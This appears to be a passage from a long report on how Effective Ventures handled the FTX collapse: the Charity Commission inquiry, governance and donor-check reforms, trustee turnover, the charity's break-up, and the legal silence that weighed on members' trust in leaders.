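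An inquiry into practices would lose little if witnesses insisted on anonymity. Pilots' confidential reports are useful to aviation without the pilots' names. Suppose a review had found that several senior people heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, each assumed someone else was dealing with them, and nobody wrote anything down. Organizations could use that finding to design a better procedure without knowing who the people were.

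Anonymity is a much bigger problem for an inquiry that is supposed to restore trust. A member who suspects a particular leader wants to know about that leader, and in such a small network readers would guess at the names anyway. In a passage that appears in the dossier, Bensinger argued that investigators could share sensitive facts privately and still publish the broad outline and many of the details, with basic steps to protect the innocent. He was willing to leave out some names and events. A report like that could settle whether CEA ever assessed Bankman-Fried, but readers would have to take the investigator's word for anything about individuals.

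Jason suggested a way to make that word more credible, which the dossier's author endorsed. Before the investigation began, EV would publish its questions for the investigator, who would commit to answering each on a scale from "ruled out" to "almost certain". The questions would include whether anyone at EV had discouraged, threatened or tried to silence people with concerns about Bankman-Fried, and whether anyone had been negligent in vetting him by the normal standards for charities. If EV then withheld an answer, readers could draw their own conclusions.

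This answers much of the objection that readers cannot tell how thorough an anonymous report is. It might have been reckless in early 2023, when a published finding of negligence would have helped anyone who wanted to sue EV, but it would have been much safer by late 2024.

Finding a credible investigator is difficult. Habryka considered offering Lightcone for the job. The dossier's author favored Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and suggested that people who took the annual EA survey could vote on the candidates. Both organizations belong to the movement, so some skeptics would have distrusted them.

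Robinson's objection to outsiders is weaker. He thought they would find EA's social dynamics hard to follow and that EA members have unusually high standards of evidence. But EV had relied on an outside firm for its own investigation, and an outsider could have worked with an adviser from inside the movement. A review of donor checks, for example, would mainly require someone who understands fraud and charity governance. Robinson argued in the same post that EA organizations undervalue this sort of professional experience.

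He also objected to the cost, given what EV had spent on Mintz. A wider inquiry need not cost as much. One commenter under Bensinger's question guessed that it would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's time. Even a second bill of $750,000 would have been less than 1% of the more than $100 million that EV's projects budgeted annually. Whether the money would do more good elsewhere depends mostly on how likely another such donor is and how much a review would improve the movement's chances of noticing one.

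Finally, Robinson worried that publicizing every error of judgment would make leaders too cautious. This is a good reason to keep individuals' names out of a review, and blameless postmortems exist partly to address this problem. Overall, his case against an inquiry meant to restore trust is fairly strong, because such an inquiry would need named people, willing witnesses and an investigator whom both sides believed. An inquiry into practices could have worked without most of these.

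### Since 2024

No independent review or full history of EA's relationship with FTX appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest is an attempt that an anonymous volunteer posted in April 2024 and described in a reply to Bensinger's question. The volunteer went through events in order and asked at each point how EA might have contributed to the crime, how much that mattered and what the movement should change. But a volunteer cannot open EV's files or require anyone to answer questions.

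An inquiry would also be harder now. Witnesses would have to recall conversations from eight years ago, and every trustee who was on EV's boards when FTX failed had left by 2024. Robinson expected both EV charities to dissolve once their projects had moved out. Someone else would then have to keep the Mintz report and decide who may read it.

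## The British regulator's inquiry and the reform and break-up of Effective Ventures

One outside body, the Charity Commission, investigated EV's British arm for 17 months and published its findings. The Commission can order a charity to hand over documents and make individuals answer questions, powers that an investigator hired by EA's members would not have had. During the inquiry, EV rewrote many of its own rules, replaced all the trustees it had when FTX failed, and decided to break itself up.

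### What the Charity Commission asked and found

EV's British trustees reported the problem to the regulator on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said that the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and that two trustees had positions connected with FTX. The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December, with two questions:

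1. How much were the charity's assets at risk, and were the trustees meeting their legal duty to protect them?
2. How well did the trustees govern and administer the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest?

When the inquiry became public early in 2023, Howie Lempel, the British arm's interim chief executive, wrote that it was not an allegation of wrongdoing, and the Commission had seen no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees. But after such an inquiry, the regulator can appoint a manager to run the charity or replace its trustees. One reader of Lempel's post skimmed ten old inquiry reports and found that four of the charities had closed and that the regulator had intervened over the trustees of four more. Another reader pointed out that many of the published cases began with obvious misconduct, so they were a poor guide to EV's prospects.

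The Commission published its report on 22 May 2024. On the first question, it only praised the trustees, concluding that they had acted "diligently and quickly" and cooperated fully. They had set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering". Handling money you suspect to be criminal can be an offence in Britain, and this clearance protects those who do so. The trustees had also kept Beckstead and MacAskill out of decisions about the bankruptcy.

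The weaknesses the Commission found dated from before the collapse. EV did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. Its governing document explained how to manage a conflict, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize one. This mattered most for Beckstead and MacAskill, whose overlapping roles the Commission found unclear. EV also had financial policies that people did not follow or regularly review as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

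According to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, which reproduces data from the public register, the British charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the following year. Over the same period, its staff grew from 29 to 49.

The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money. It used its legal powers several times to obtain information and documents from the trustees and others, and it gave EV formal guidance. Some of that guidance concerned safeguarding, which came up because EV had reported an incident unrelated to FTX. Some commenters on EV's announcement of the result were somewhat more critical than the regulator. One wrote that EV had fallen below the expected standard in several areas and had since corrected the problems. Another was frustrated that a movement that criticizes other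 charities as ineffective had lacked basic controls at one of its own core organizations.

The Commission examined whether the trustees had met their legal duties, and trustees can meet those duties and still misjudge a donor. Its published findings do not cover what checks EV made before accepting FTX's money, or whether any trustee had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried. Mintz answered a different question, and the public did not learn from either investigation whether EV had reason to distrust its donor.

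### Executives, budgets and conflicts of interest

In October 2024, Robinson described EV's internal reforms. He wrote that EV had acted on its own initiative in making all the changes the Commission mentioned, and that the boards had been discussing reforms before FTX failed but had done little about them. Most of what outsiders know about how the new rules work comes from him. He ran the American arm while EV introduced them, so he is not a neutral judge, though he volunteers a fair number of failures.

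EV started by hiring chief executives to take over decisions from its volunteer trustees. Lempel took charge of the British arm in November 2022, and Robinson joined the American one two months later. By Robinson's count, this reduced the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. In mid-2022 EV had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered every project that operated in Britain, and the American arm had none. EV also built a legal team and put more experienced people in charge of its finances.

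The evidence on whether outside professionals improved matters is mixed. A commenter who had also wanted EV to hire more of them listed EV's major problems in a spreadsheet and noted whether experts from outside the movement had helped. The outside experts had done better than EA insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. A second commenter had tried the same exercise, with similar results. Another reader suggested that someone who arrives in the middle of a crisis has to work with a system that other people designed, which makes these results weaker evidence against experts.

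In 2022 some EV projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect they were using EV's general funds, which nobody had assigned to them, and EV had no procedure for a project that ran out of money. Robinson called this fault embarrassing. EV's financial reforms set rules on when projects could spend, required them to hold reserves and improved budgeting. The American arm also changed auditors. In late 2024 EV was still making improvements that its auditors had asked for, such as reconciling its accounts more often.

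One reader asked whether these controls would have helped if FTX had been honest and the crypto market had simply crashed. The cryptocurrency Ethereum lost about three-fifths of its total value in the year to November 2022, and FTX's giving might have fallen with the market. Another commenter replied that reserves allow a project to close in an orderly way, without leaving its bills to other projects, but cannot replace half of a charity's income. Relying on one donor is therefore still risky for a charity with reserves, and a charity that could lose half its income without serious disruption would probably be holding money it ought to spend.

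EV's conflict-of-interest rules had to go further than the Commission's main criticism implied. A form for new trustees would not have covered Beckstead's or MacAskill's work for FTX, since both joined EV's board years before the FTX Foundation existed. EV therefore made disclosure an ongoing requirement. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), EV asks for declarations of conflicts at the start of every board meeting and with every written resolution, and its lawyers keep a register. New trustees receive training and list their investments, gifts and close relationships. Staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, management or grants.

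There is some evidence that people follow these rules. Robinson wrote that trustees often withdrew from decisions even when the policy did not require it, and a trustee who had served before the collapse told him that members now felt more comfortable suggesting that a colleague withdraw. He was slightly worried that they withdrew too often and deprived the board of useful votes. Evidence of this kind, about what Argyris and Schön call theory-in-use, is much harder to find for EV's other reforms.

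EV already had a whistleblowing policy, but the procedures were unclear and some employees may not have known it existed. EV made the policy easier to find, named several people who could receive a report, and set up ways to write anonymously to the boards. It did not promise absolute confidentiality, because an investigation might require a whistleblower's name. By late 2024, while it was helping projects leave, EV had stopped giving regular reminders of the policy.

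The new channels might have helped the CEA employee who suggested in 2018 or 2019 that Bankman-Fried leave the board. They would have done less for most of the people who complained about him, because EV built the channels for its own staff and those people had worked at Alameda.

### The new checks on donors

After the collapse, EV began running background checks on everyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to it or any of its projects. It also became more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and kept a central list of people whose donations it would not accept. Robinson knew of at least one project that decided not to approach a donor as a result. By October 2024, EV had not returned any donations because of these concerns.

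EV had announced similar donor checks in February 2021, after the legal trouble of the earlier crypto donor. The operations team said that an outside firm now checked every donor who gave more than $20,000 a year, and that a second firm, TRM Labs, would trace the origin of cryptocurrency donations. The threshold EV adopted after FTX was two and a half times as high. The 2021 rules covered all the projects then in the same legal entity, including 80,000 Hours and EA Funds.

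This change hardly matters for a case like FTX, because EV received nearly $27 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022, far above either limit. Robinson also pointed out that $50,000 was less than 0.1% of what the two charities received in 2023. It matters more whether anyone carries out the check and what it can find. Robinson acknowledged that EV had a policy before November 2022 but did not know how much work people had put into it. EV does not appear to have said whether anyone checked Bankman-Fried under the 2021 rules, or what any such check found.

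Even a thorough check would probably have cleared him. EV's main tool is World-Check, a commercial database that relies primarily on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so someone the authorities have not yet caught may have a clean record. Robinson thought the new process would probably not have uncovered the fraud, and said that doing so would have required at least an expert financial audit.

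The judgment of character is the part of the process with the best chance of keeping out FTX's money. Several people had accused Bankman-Fried of dishonesty in 2018, and under the later standard EV could have refused him for that reason without proving a crime. But a database search would not have been enough, because whoever carried out the check would have needed to hear the accusations and take them seriously after four years of his apparent success.

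Large donors could also give charities much better evidence than a background check provides. In the discussion under *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, one commenter argued that a competent forensic accountant would have noticed within days that FTX mixed customers' money with its own. Charities could not have sent in an accountant themselves, but they could have asked for assurance from an independent firm before accepting very large sums from certain kinds of company.

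The commenter also noted that FTX's auditors were small firms for a company of its size, and that their 2021 reports gave no opinion on its internal financial controls. Private companies often do not pay for such an opinion, so its absence proved nothing. But anyone reassured that FTX had passed an audit could have learned from the reports how little the auditors had vouched for. Scrutinizing only its few largest donors in this way would take a charity less work than searching a database for every donor above $50,000, and would have been more likely to reveal problems at FTX.

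### Whether replacing the trustees was reform

By 2024 both boards had turned over completely. Robinson gave several reasons for the departures:

- Some trustees could contribute little because they had to stay out of everything related to FTX.
- Some were exhausted or wanted to spend their time on other work.
- One left after a claim of misconduct that was unrelated to FTX.
- One disagreed with the board and with EA's leadership.

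Robinson's list does not include anyone whom EV removed for poor judgment about Bankman-Fried. The July 2024 dossier included the question of whether any leader had lost a job or been reprimanded over FTX, and the list is about as close as EV came to answering it. Beckstead and MacAskill resigned during the regulator's inquiry, but EV has never said that their conduct was a reason.

Several departures would probably have happened without the scandal. In early 2024, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel left the British board and Nicole Ross left the American one. According to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, all three had wanted to leave earlier, McCauley and Zabel by about a year, but had stayed to help EV through the crisis and find successors.

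Kagan's resignation is the hardest to count as reform, because with her EV lost a critic of its own response to the collapse.

After her replacements joined the American board, commenters under *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* noticed in 2023 that all four members worked or had worked at Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder. Two of the four were also EV employees and would have to recuse themselves from some votes. Beckstead, who was still on the board, could not take part in anything involving FTX, so very few trustees were free to decide the most important questions. A year later the board added Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations.

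The way EV chose later trustees is better evidence of reform. EV gave more weight to experience of running organizations and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA, and it made integrity an explicit criterion. Candidates had to list their conflicts of interest and any past conduct that might cause controversy. EV contacted the references they supplied as well as former colleagues it selected itself, and project leaders could object to a finalist. These steps would help a board notice problems with a candidate, whatever the reason for the vacancy.

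EV also struggled to find any new trustees. Its boards met twice a week for many months, British law makes it very difficult to pay charity trustees, and before the settlement, candidates could not see legally privileged material about the risks they would be taking on. These difficulties reasonably explain why EV recruited from its own network and kept tired trustees in office. EV replaced trustees and improved how it selected them, but the turnover was not a form of accountability, because EV did not tell the public whether the previous trustees had done their jobs well.

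### Why EV broke itself up

In November 2023, after a year of reforms, the boards decided that every project should leave Effective Ventures. It announced the plan the following month and expected it to take one or two years. Robinson attributed the decision to three problems with housing so many different projects in the same charities.

The projects shared legal risk, as the FTX estate's claim had shown. A larger pool of money also made EV a more attractive target for lawsuits, and each additional activity added a possible reason to sue.

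They also wanted to take different risks. Some projects depended on speaking publicly and used the EA name, while others had no EA branding and little need for publicity. Although the restrictions on public statements about FTX protected all the projects, they harmed some much more than others. EV had never told projects when they joined how much risk it was willing to accept.

Finally, the boards could not supervise each project properly. EV's trustees spent more time on their duties than trustees of a typical nonprofit, but they divided it among about a dozen projects, so each project got less attention than an ordinary board of its own would have given it. This could happen without anyone neglecting their duties, and it could have continued even after EV hired chief executives.

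Most of the projects wanted to leave anyway. Robinson still thought the movement needed fiscal sponsors, but believed starting a new one would be easier than repairing EV, which had two boards, two chief executives and a damaged reputation.

Projects that leave EV must arrange their own payroll, accounting and legal advice, which is a particular burden for small ones. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that the operations team at CEA, a large project, grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, including transfers from EV. Departing projects must also find good trustees, which EV itself had struggled to do.

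### What had left by late 2026

The exits took longer than planned. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reported in May 2024 that the British arm intended to close in 2025, but it was still on the charity register in May 2026. The dates below come mainly from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK); the first comes from Giving What We Can.

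| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Became independent on 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Became independent on 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Became independent on 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Became independent on 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial (a fellowship for teenagers) | Became independent on 11 April 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact, Longview Philanthropy and the magazine Asterisk | Had left by early 2026 |
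| Wytham Abbey | Closed; EV sold the building in November 2025 |
| EA Funds | Merged with CEA on 1 July 2025, inside EV |
| CEA | Still part of EV in early 2026 |

EV first offered Wytham Abbey for sale at the price it had paid in 2022, then cut the price on the advice of valuers. It wrote off £8.6 million of the property's value and sold the house for £6 million.

By January 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had decided to leave Effective Ventures (EV). In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, it said that it wanted its own operations staff and a governance structure suited to its work. Two years later it was the last project left in EV, and it hoped to leave in early to mid-2026. A reader asked why it still planned to, since it now had EV to itself. The reply was that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in each country, while a new structure would need only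 one. As of early December 2026, CEA does not appear to have announced that it has left.

The British charity was by then much smaller. Its income in the year to June 2025 was £12.1 million, and it had three trustees, all of whom had joined since 2023. It does not plan to take on new projects and expects to close once its last project has left.

After the break-up, whether EV's reforms last depends on the organizations that left. Robinson expected some to adopt EV's policies almost unchanged and others to revise them heavily. The head of Giving What We Can at the time credited EV with helping it start out with sound governance. No public survey covers how the other projects now check donors or handle conflicts, so outsiders can't tell whether they still use the rules EV spent a year improving.

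### What EV rethought, and who now passes on a warning

Most of EV's internal changes were single-loop, meaning that EV kept its aims, such as sound accounts and honest trustees, and adopted better ways of achieving them. Hiring chief executives went somewhat further, because EV gave up the idea that volunteers could run an organization of that size in their spare time. Giving more weight to a donor's character changed an aim as well as a procedure, since EV was now prepared to turn down money that looked legal.

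The break-up is the clearest case of double-loop learning, but there were signs of trouble before FTX. *Our mistakes*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's public list of its own errors, names running too many projects between 2016 and 2020 as an underlying cause of many of them. Growth in 2021 and 2022 then made the same problem worse at EV, and the boards did not act on it until a crisis forced them to.

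According to its 2025 accounts, EV's British arm still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, and its plan for losing that support relied on the funder giving ample warning. Open Philanthropy had a far longer record than FTX and good reason to give notice, but EV had recently seen a major donor disappear within days. Moving projects into separate charities also gives them little protection against losing a donor if the same one funds most of them.

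Separate organizations may also find it harder to share warnings. When the projects were part of EV, its list of unwelcome donors applied to all of them, although some fundraisers did not know who was on it. An independent organization that turns down a donor because of private doubts has little reason to tell the others, since the doubts may be wrong and the donor may sue. Robinson thought, however, that independent projects would find it easier to keep track of their own decisions, and that is probably true within each organization.

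The old arrangement had not handled warnings well either. The complaints of 2018 and the Slack message of July 2022 both reached several senior people, but neither led to much. The shared legal structure gave people the opportunity to act on a warning but made no one responsible for doing so.

The organizations also remain close. 80,000 Hours (2025) set up two new British entities, each with its own board. The seven board members it announced included CEA's chief operating officer, EV's general counsel, Longview's chief operating officer and a grantmaker from Open Philanthropy. These people could easily pass on a concern about a donor, but they could also all know and like the same donor, which would make the separate boards less independent in their judgment than their legal form suggests.

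CEA's community health team is the closest thing the separate charities have to a shared channel for concerns. EV consulted it when choosing trustees, and in the year to June 2025 it advised more than 70 organizers of groups and projects. But that advice was mostly about norms and interpersonal conflict, and assessing a donor's finances requires different skills. To handle warnings about donors, the charities would need an agreed place to record a concern, a person responsible for looking into it and a rule about who hears the result. Neither EV's announcement of the break-up nor Robinson's account of the reforms describes such a system.

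## Legal silence and its cost to trust

In the year EV rewrote its rules, the people there who had known Bankman-Fried said very little about him in public. CEA, 80,000 Hours and MacAskill had published statements soon after the collapse, but they did not go on to tell the rest of the movement what they had heard about him over the years, or how EV had decided to take his money. EV restricted such statements on legal advice. Robinson later concluded that the policy had made it much harder for the movement to understand what had happened, and had reduced trust in its leaders.

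### What EV's staff could say, and when

In November 2022 EV began requiring central approval for everything its staff and trustees published about FTX, including forum posts and podcast interviews. It relaxed the policy in stages, according to Robinson's October 2024 account.

| Date | What still needed approval |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Any public statement about FTX |
| Late December 2022 | Slightly less than before |
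| February 2023 | Comments on EV's relationship with FTX or on EV's legal structure |
| October 2024 | Comments on the details of the FTX settlement and its legal implications, or on EV's legal structure |

The biggest change came in February 2023, when staff became free to discuss the fraud and its lessons for the movement without approval. They still needed approval to discuss EV's own dealings with FTX, which many readers most wanted to know about, though EV supplied some pre-approved wording.

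EV explained the looser rules badly to its staff, and some were scared or confused and kept saying as little as possible. Even in 2024, while Robinson was preparing his account, he and his colleagues found parts of the policy that still needed clarifying.

EV was open about holding back. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, told forum readers in November 2022 that they would hear much less than they wanted. He cited legal risk, but also overwork and a shortage of facts. EV needed time even to work out how much FTX money it had, because it had to establish which of its two charities held the money, whether donations from Alameda counted, how much the projects had spent, and what the Future Fund had promised but never sent.

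### Why lawyers advised silence

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had spent much of his career on lawsuits arising from large financial failures, gave the fullest public explanation of the legal advice to stay silent. He had no inside knowledge of the case, though he had just lost a grant the Future Fund had promised him. In *The relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of sound legal advice*, Whitmer (2022) pointed out that even a blameless witness may have to pay a lawyer for many hours of work, hand over private messages and face hostile questioning.

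Memory makes this worse, because people find it hard to separate what they knew at the time from what they later read in the press. Someone who learned in November 2022 that FTX had given customers' money to Alameda might sincerely write as if they had known a year earlier. Lawyers for the FTX estate could then use that statement against a charity, because what a recipient knew can affect whether it may keep the money.

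Some forum users thought silence was pointless because the estate would find everything anyway. A commenter under Whitmer's post disagreed, arguing that the estate had limited money for investigations and could not search every target thoroughly. A careless public remark could show its lawyers where to look and help them get a judge's permission to demand more documents.

Silence also protected other people. Anyone who described events in 2018 or 2022 would have had to describe what colleagues did, and readers could have guessed who those colleagues were. Whitmer added that a muddled public record could harm FTX's creditors, since the estate pays its lawyers with money that would otherwise go to creditors.

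Bankman-Fried was ignoring similar advice at the time by posting on Twitter and talking to reporters. Legal experts told Reuters that he might have damaged his defense (Goudsward, *FTX founder's remarks pose challenge for his lawyers*, 2022).

### The particular problems of EV

EV had to protect its legal privilege in two countries. British law protects fewer communications between lawyers and clients than American law does, and Americans are more likely to sue. If EV's British and American charities had shared legal advice carelessly, they might have been left with only the weaker British protection while still facing the higher American risk of being sued.

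Privilege therefore hindered learning inside EV as well as outside it. Managers could not fully explain the risks to their staff, because doing so might later have helped an opponent in court, and this made it harder to correct employees' mistaken beliefs. Some people at EV came to believe their lawyers' original advice about privilege had been wrong, which further slowed the loosening of the policy.

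EV's silence came close to what Argyris calls a defensive routine, since its reasons for keeping quiet were themselves partly secret. But unlike people in a typical defensive routine, EV announced at the start that it would say little, and its American chief executive eventually published a critical account of the policy.

One of Whitmer's readers worried that legal caution could also obstruct reform. If a leader called for stricter checks on donors, an opposing lawyer might treat this as an admission that the old checks had been inadequate. Whitmer thought reformers could avoid this by working from court records and press reports, without asking anyone involved to say more. That approach could help with general controls, but it could not reveal what EV's trustees had discussed among themselves.

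EV's shared legal structure was another reason for caution. If something MacAskill or CEA said about FTX had led to a lawsuit, every other EV project would have shared the cost, so EV chose a strict policy. EV had never made its structure widely known, so many observers did not realize how many apparently unconnected people were following the same policy.

### MacAskill's 17 months

MacAskill began drafting a post and replies to forum comments shortly after the collapse. He also had many requests from journalists and was inclined to defend EA on podcasts. His personal lawyers strongly opposed this on general principle, having seen other people regret speaking about ongoing cases. Advisers told him things would be clearer by January 2023, which did not seem long to wait, but they kept pushing the date back.

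By March 2023 MacAskill felt ready to speak and had finished a post. Mintz, which was still investigating, objected because other witnesses might read it and adjust what they told investigators. As he remembers it, the firm said roughly that his draft was right on the line where it would consider resigning if he published. EV generally wanted to follow the firm's view, but it could not share its legal advice with him, so he struggled to judge the downsides of speaking for himself.

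The investigation and the settlement with the estate were complete by December. MacAskill then traveled for two months, and the schedule of Sam Harris, one of the podcast hosts, delayed the recording until March 2024. The interviews and forum post appeared in April. Very roughly, his own lawyers' advice accounts for the first four months of the delay, the investigation and settlement for the next nine, and ordinary scheduling for the last four.

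Mintz had a sound reason to object, since investigators learn more from witnesses who have not heard each other's stories. But the movement gained little by waiting for a first-hand account from MacAskill, one of the central figures, because EV published only one finding from the investigation this was meant to protect. TIME's report about the early warnings went 13 months without a detailed reply from him. He wrote that he was sorry about this and had wanted to answer as soon as the article came out.

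He still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been. His clearest regret was not assuming from the start that everything would take years.

### Whether the policy was a mistake

Robinson joined EV after it adopted the policy and mostly left the subject to colleagues, so he was partly reconstructing other people's reasons. He wrote that EV was fairly confident even at the time that the policy was too strict. When its managers pressed their outside lawyers to explain the advice, they often found it broader than necessary, and they repeatedly identified subjects that staff could safely discuss. But the few people able to revise the policy were busy with other emergencies, and one of them later regretted spending so much time getting individual statements approved instead of studying the law and fixing the policy.

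He also thought EV should have explained the policy publicly much earlier. Kagan and another trustee had planned to do so, but both left their boards. Robinson meant to finish their drafts, but found the subject more complicated than he had expected and put it off. For most of his time in the job, nobody at EV was clearly responsible for its overall communications.

Even so, he was "very unsure" that a strict policy had been wrong. It may have protected people from lawsuits they did not deserve, though nobody can know which lawsuits EV avoided. The trustees and executives also had neither the legal experience nor the time to overrule their lawyers with confidence. EV's failure to explain the policy is easier to judge, because it could have published a plain description of its structure and of the subjects its staff could not discuss, and still revealed nothing about Bankman-Fried.

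In the discussion under MacAskill's post, Nathan Young suggested that if donors had thought it worth spending some number of millions on building the community, it might have been worth risking a fifth of that sum on lawsuits to spare its members so much frustration. Jason, the commenter who had proposed a scale for reporting an investigator's findings, replied that someone other than the speaker might be sued. Jason thought it would be unfair to impose that risk on people who had not agreed to it, although someone could have promised to cover their losses.

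A commenter called Denis, who had worked for 20 years at a multinational company, thought the lawyers had been right about public relations as well. If EA's leaders said they should have done better, he argued, the public would take it as an admission of wrongdoing. He wanted them to say only that Bankman-Fried had defrauded EA along with everyone else.

Jason accepted that there was a reasonable case for the usual corporate response to a scandal, which is to say nothing and hope that people lose interest. But companies that do this also tend to quickly remove everyone close to the scandal, whether or not they did anything wrong. The removals show that the company takes the matter seriously and make a public investigation less necessary. Under this approach, EV would have cut ties with MacAskill and Beckstead almost at once, which Jason did not think would have been fair. But he objected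 that leaders could not reject quick removals as unfair and then reject a truth-seeking investigation because companies do not normally hold one.

He also pointed out that charities in trouble usually have to satisfy many independent donors. EV had one very large donor, Open Philanthropy, which was close to being an insider. EV was therefore under less pressure than most charities to show outsiders that it had dealt with the problem.

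The objection is stronger for organizations than for individuals. Jason had "very little doubt" that lawyers were right to tell anyone with significant personal exposure to keep quiet, and he included everyone who had worked for or formally advised the FTX Foundation in that group. A person in that position could have lost their savings to legal fees. But a charity exists to serve other people, and its lawyers are likely to give too little weight to what those people lose from its silence. EV's boards had to weigh that loss themselves, and by Robinson's account they did not feel able to.

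### What an outsider could infer from silence

Jason also thought that anyone worried about lawsuits had a reason to publish facts that would discourage people from suing. On that view, the lack of a denial is some evidence that an accusation is true. He gave the example of a person who would deny a false accusation 75% of the time.

Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a leader ignored a serious warning, and assumes that a guilty leader would never deny it. If an innocent leader would deny it 75% of the time, silence raises the reader's estimate to about 31%. If lawyers are stopping almost everyone from speaking, so that an innocent leader would deny it only 5% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 10.5%.

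A blanket policy of silence keeps readers from suspecting innocent people just because they are silent, but it doesn't remove any suspicion readers already had. One reader of Whitmer's post asked whether everyone who had to keep quiet would live under "a vague cloud of suspicion" for five to seven years.

The silence was not complete. Soon after the collapse, a forum user asked whether FTX had paid for Wytham Abbey and was told that the money came from a separate grant, and that none came from FTX or people affiliated with it. This suggests that EV could release a reassuring fact when it had one. But it is weak evidence about the questions EV left unanswered, because the source of one grant is much easier to establish than what several people heard in 2018.

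### What other organizations did

80,000 Hours was part of EV, but Rob Wiblin, one of its best-known staff members, was among the quickest to react. Wiblin, who hosts its podcast and had interviewed Bankman-Fried, waited for the Future Fund's team to speak first. On 11 November 2022, after the team had resigned, he wrote in *My reaction to FTX* (Wiblin, 2022) that it was "grossly immoral" to make risky trades with customers' money without telling them. His criticism depended on press reports being accurate, and he did not discuss what anyone at 80,000 Hours had known.

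Open Philanthropy was not part of EV or covered by its policy, but its leader also chose to wait, mainly for a non-legal reason. In *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) said he wanted a public discussion of the warning signs and whether people had acted on them, but thought it would be more honest and thoughtful after things had calmed down, which he guessed would take weeks or months. Rethink Priorities, also independent of EV, published a statement from its leaders and then helped measure how the crisis had affected the movement.

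Habryka, the head of Lightcone, was the most outspoken leader among AI safety groups that had taken FTX money. He answered many of the questions that a forum user had put to EA's leaders in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), although he did not consider himself a good representative of those leaders. He also volunteered that, before the collapse, he had sworn his team to secrecy and told them about rumors that Bankman-Fried had done illegal things. He said that FTX had failed his own checks and that he had then failed to spread what he knew.

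Habryka expected his comments to land him in legal proceedings and thought making them was worth it. He argued that when CEA talked about legal risk, it mostly meant risk to particular people and organizations rather than to the movement. An anonymous commenter answered that caution was a healthy change after so much recklessness. Habryka replied that people like Bankman-Fried had acted recklessly while being careful about their reputations, and that more care about reputation would only make it harder for everyone else to work out the truth.

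Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also published personal reflections. No systematic comparison of what other AI safety grantees said appears to exist. One forum commenter saw a strong chance that the estate would take an interest in the top officials of any organization that had received more than $5 million from the Future Fund, so the largest recipients had the most reason to be careful.

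EV's policy explains only part of this pattern, since Wiblin spoke while he was at EV and Karnofsky waited even though he wasn't. The people who gave the fewest early details were generally those who had been closest to Bankman-Fried or to the 2018 complaints. They faced the greatest legal risk but also had the most to explain, so their silence in 2022 and 2023 could have come from legal caution or from reluctance to account for what they had known or done.

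### Who spoke once the danger had passed

If legal risk was the main reason for the silence, people should have spoken more freely as the risk fell, and the timing of later statements fits that well. MacAskill and Kagan both spoke in April 2024, a few months after the trial and EV's settlement. Robinson published his long account that October, after the Charity Commission had closed its inquiry, and wrote that EV's policy no longer stopped anyone from sharing relevant information.

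The estate's two-year deadline for suing people who had received FTX money passed in November 2024, and the estate appears not to have asked for an extension. Recipients it had not sued were then probably safe under American law, unless they had agreed to give it more time. But a grantee in New Zealand said he would not be completely certain he was safe until six years had passed, the limit under his own country's law.

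Few important accounts seem to have followed the deadline. As of early December 2026, Beckstead, who had run the FTX Foundation, does not appear to have published his own account, nor has CEA released any record of how it assessed Bankman-Fried in 2018 or 2019. The general legal danger that lawyers described in 2022 no longer explains much of this silence, though some people may still have private agreements or legal worries that outsiders cannot see, and nobody is obliged to publish an account.

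Other reasons for the silence probably matter more now. MacAskill said in 2024 that some of those involved did not want to discuss FTX, if only for the sake of their sanity, and he compared his own experience to touching an open wound. Many leaders told Robinson that harsh criticism made them reluctant to write on the forum. The delay also reduced the incentive to speak. A detailed account would have answered urgent questions from colleagues and donors in early 2023, but two years later it would mostly have reopened an argument that many people had stopped following.

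### What members said about trust

Researchers surveyed the movement twice about the effects of the collapse. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, produced with CEA, covers 1,312 people who responded in December 2022. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a smaller follow-up that ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024.

| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
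|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1,312 | Have you lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leaders? | 31% had |
| December 2022 | 1,312 | Has the community responded well so far? | 47% agreed, 21% disagreed |
| December 2022 | 1,312 | Do you want the community to look very different? | 39% agreed, 42% disagreed |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 | Do you want the community to change more than it already has because of FTX? | 46% agreed, 26% disagreed |
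| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 | Does EA have a vacuum of leadership? | 41% agreed, 22% disagreed |

In the first survey, 58% of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about organizations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, 48% about those organizations' leaders, and only 25% about EA's principles. More engaged members, who had more chance to know the leaders or notice what they were not saying, worried less about the principles but more about the organizations and leaders.

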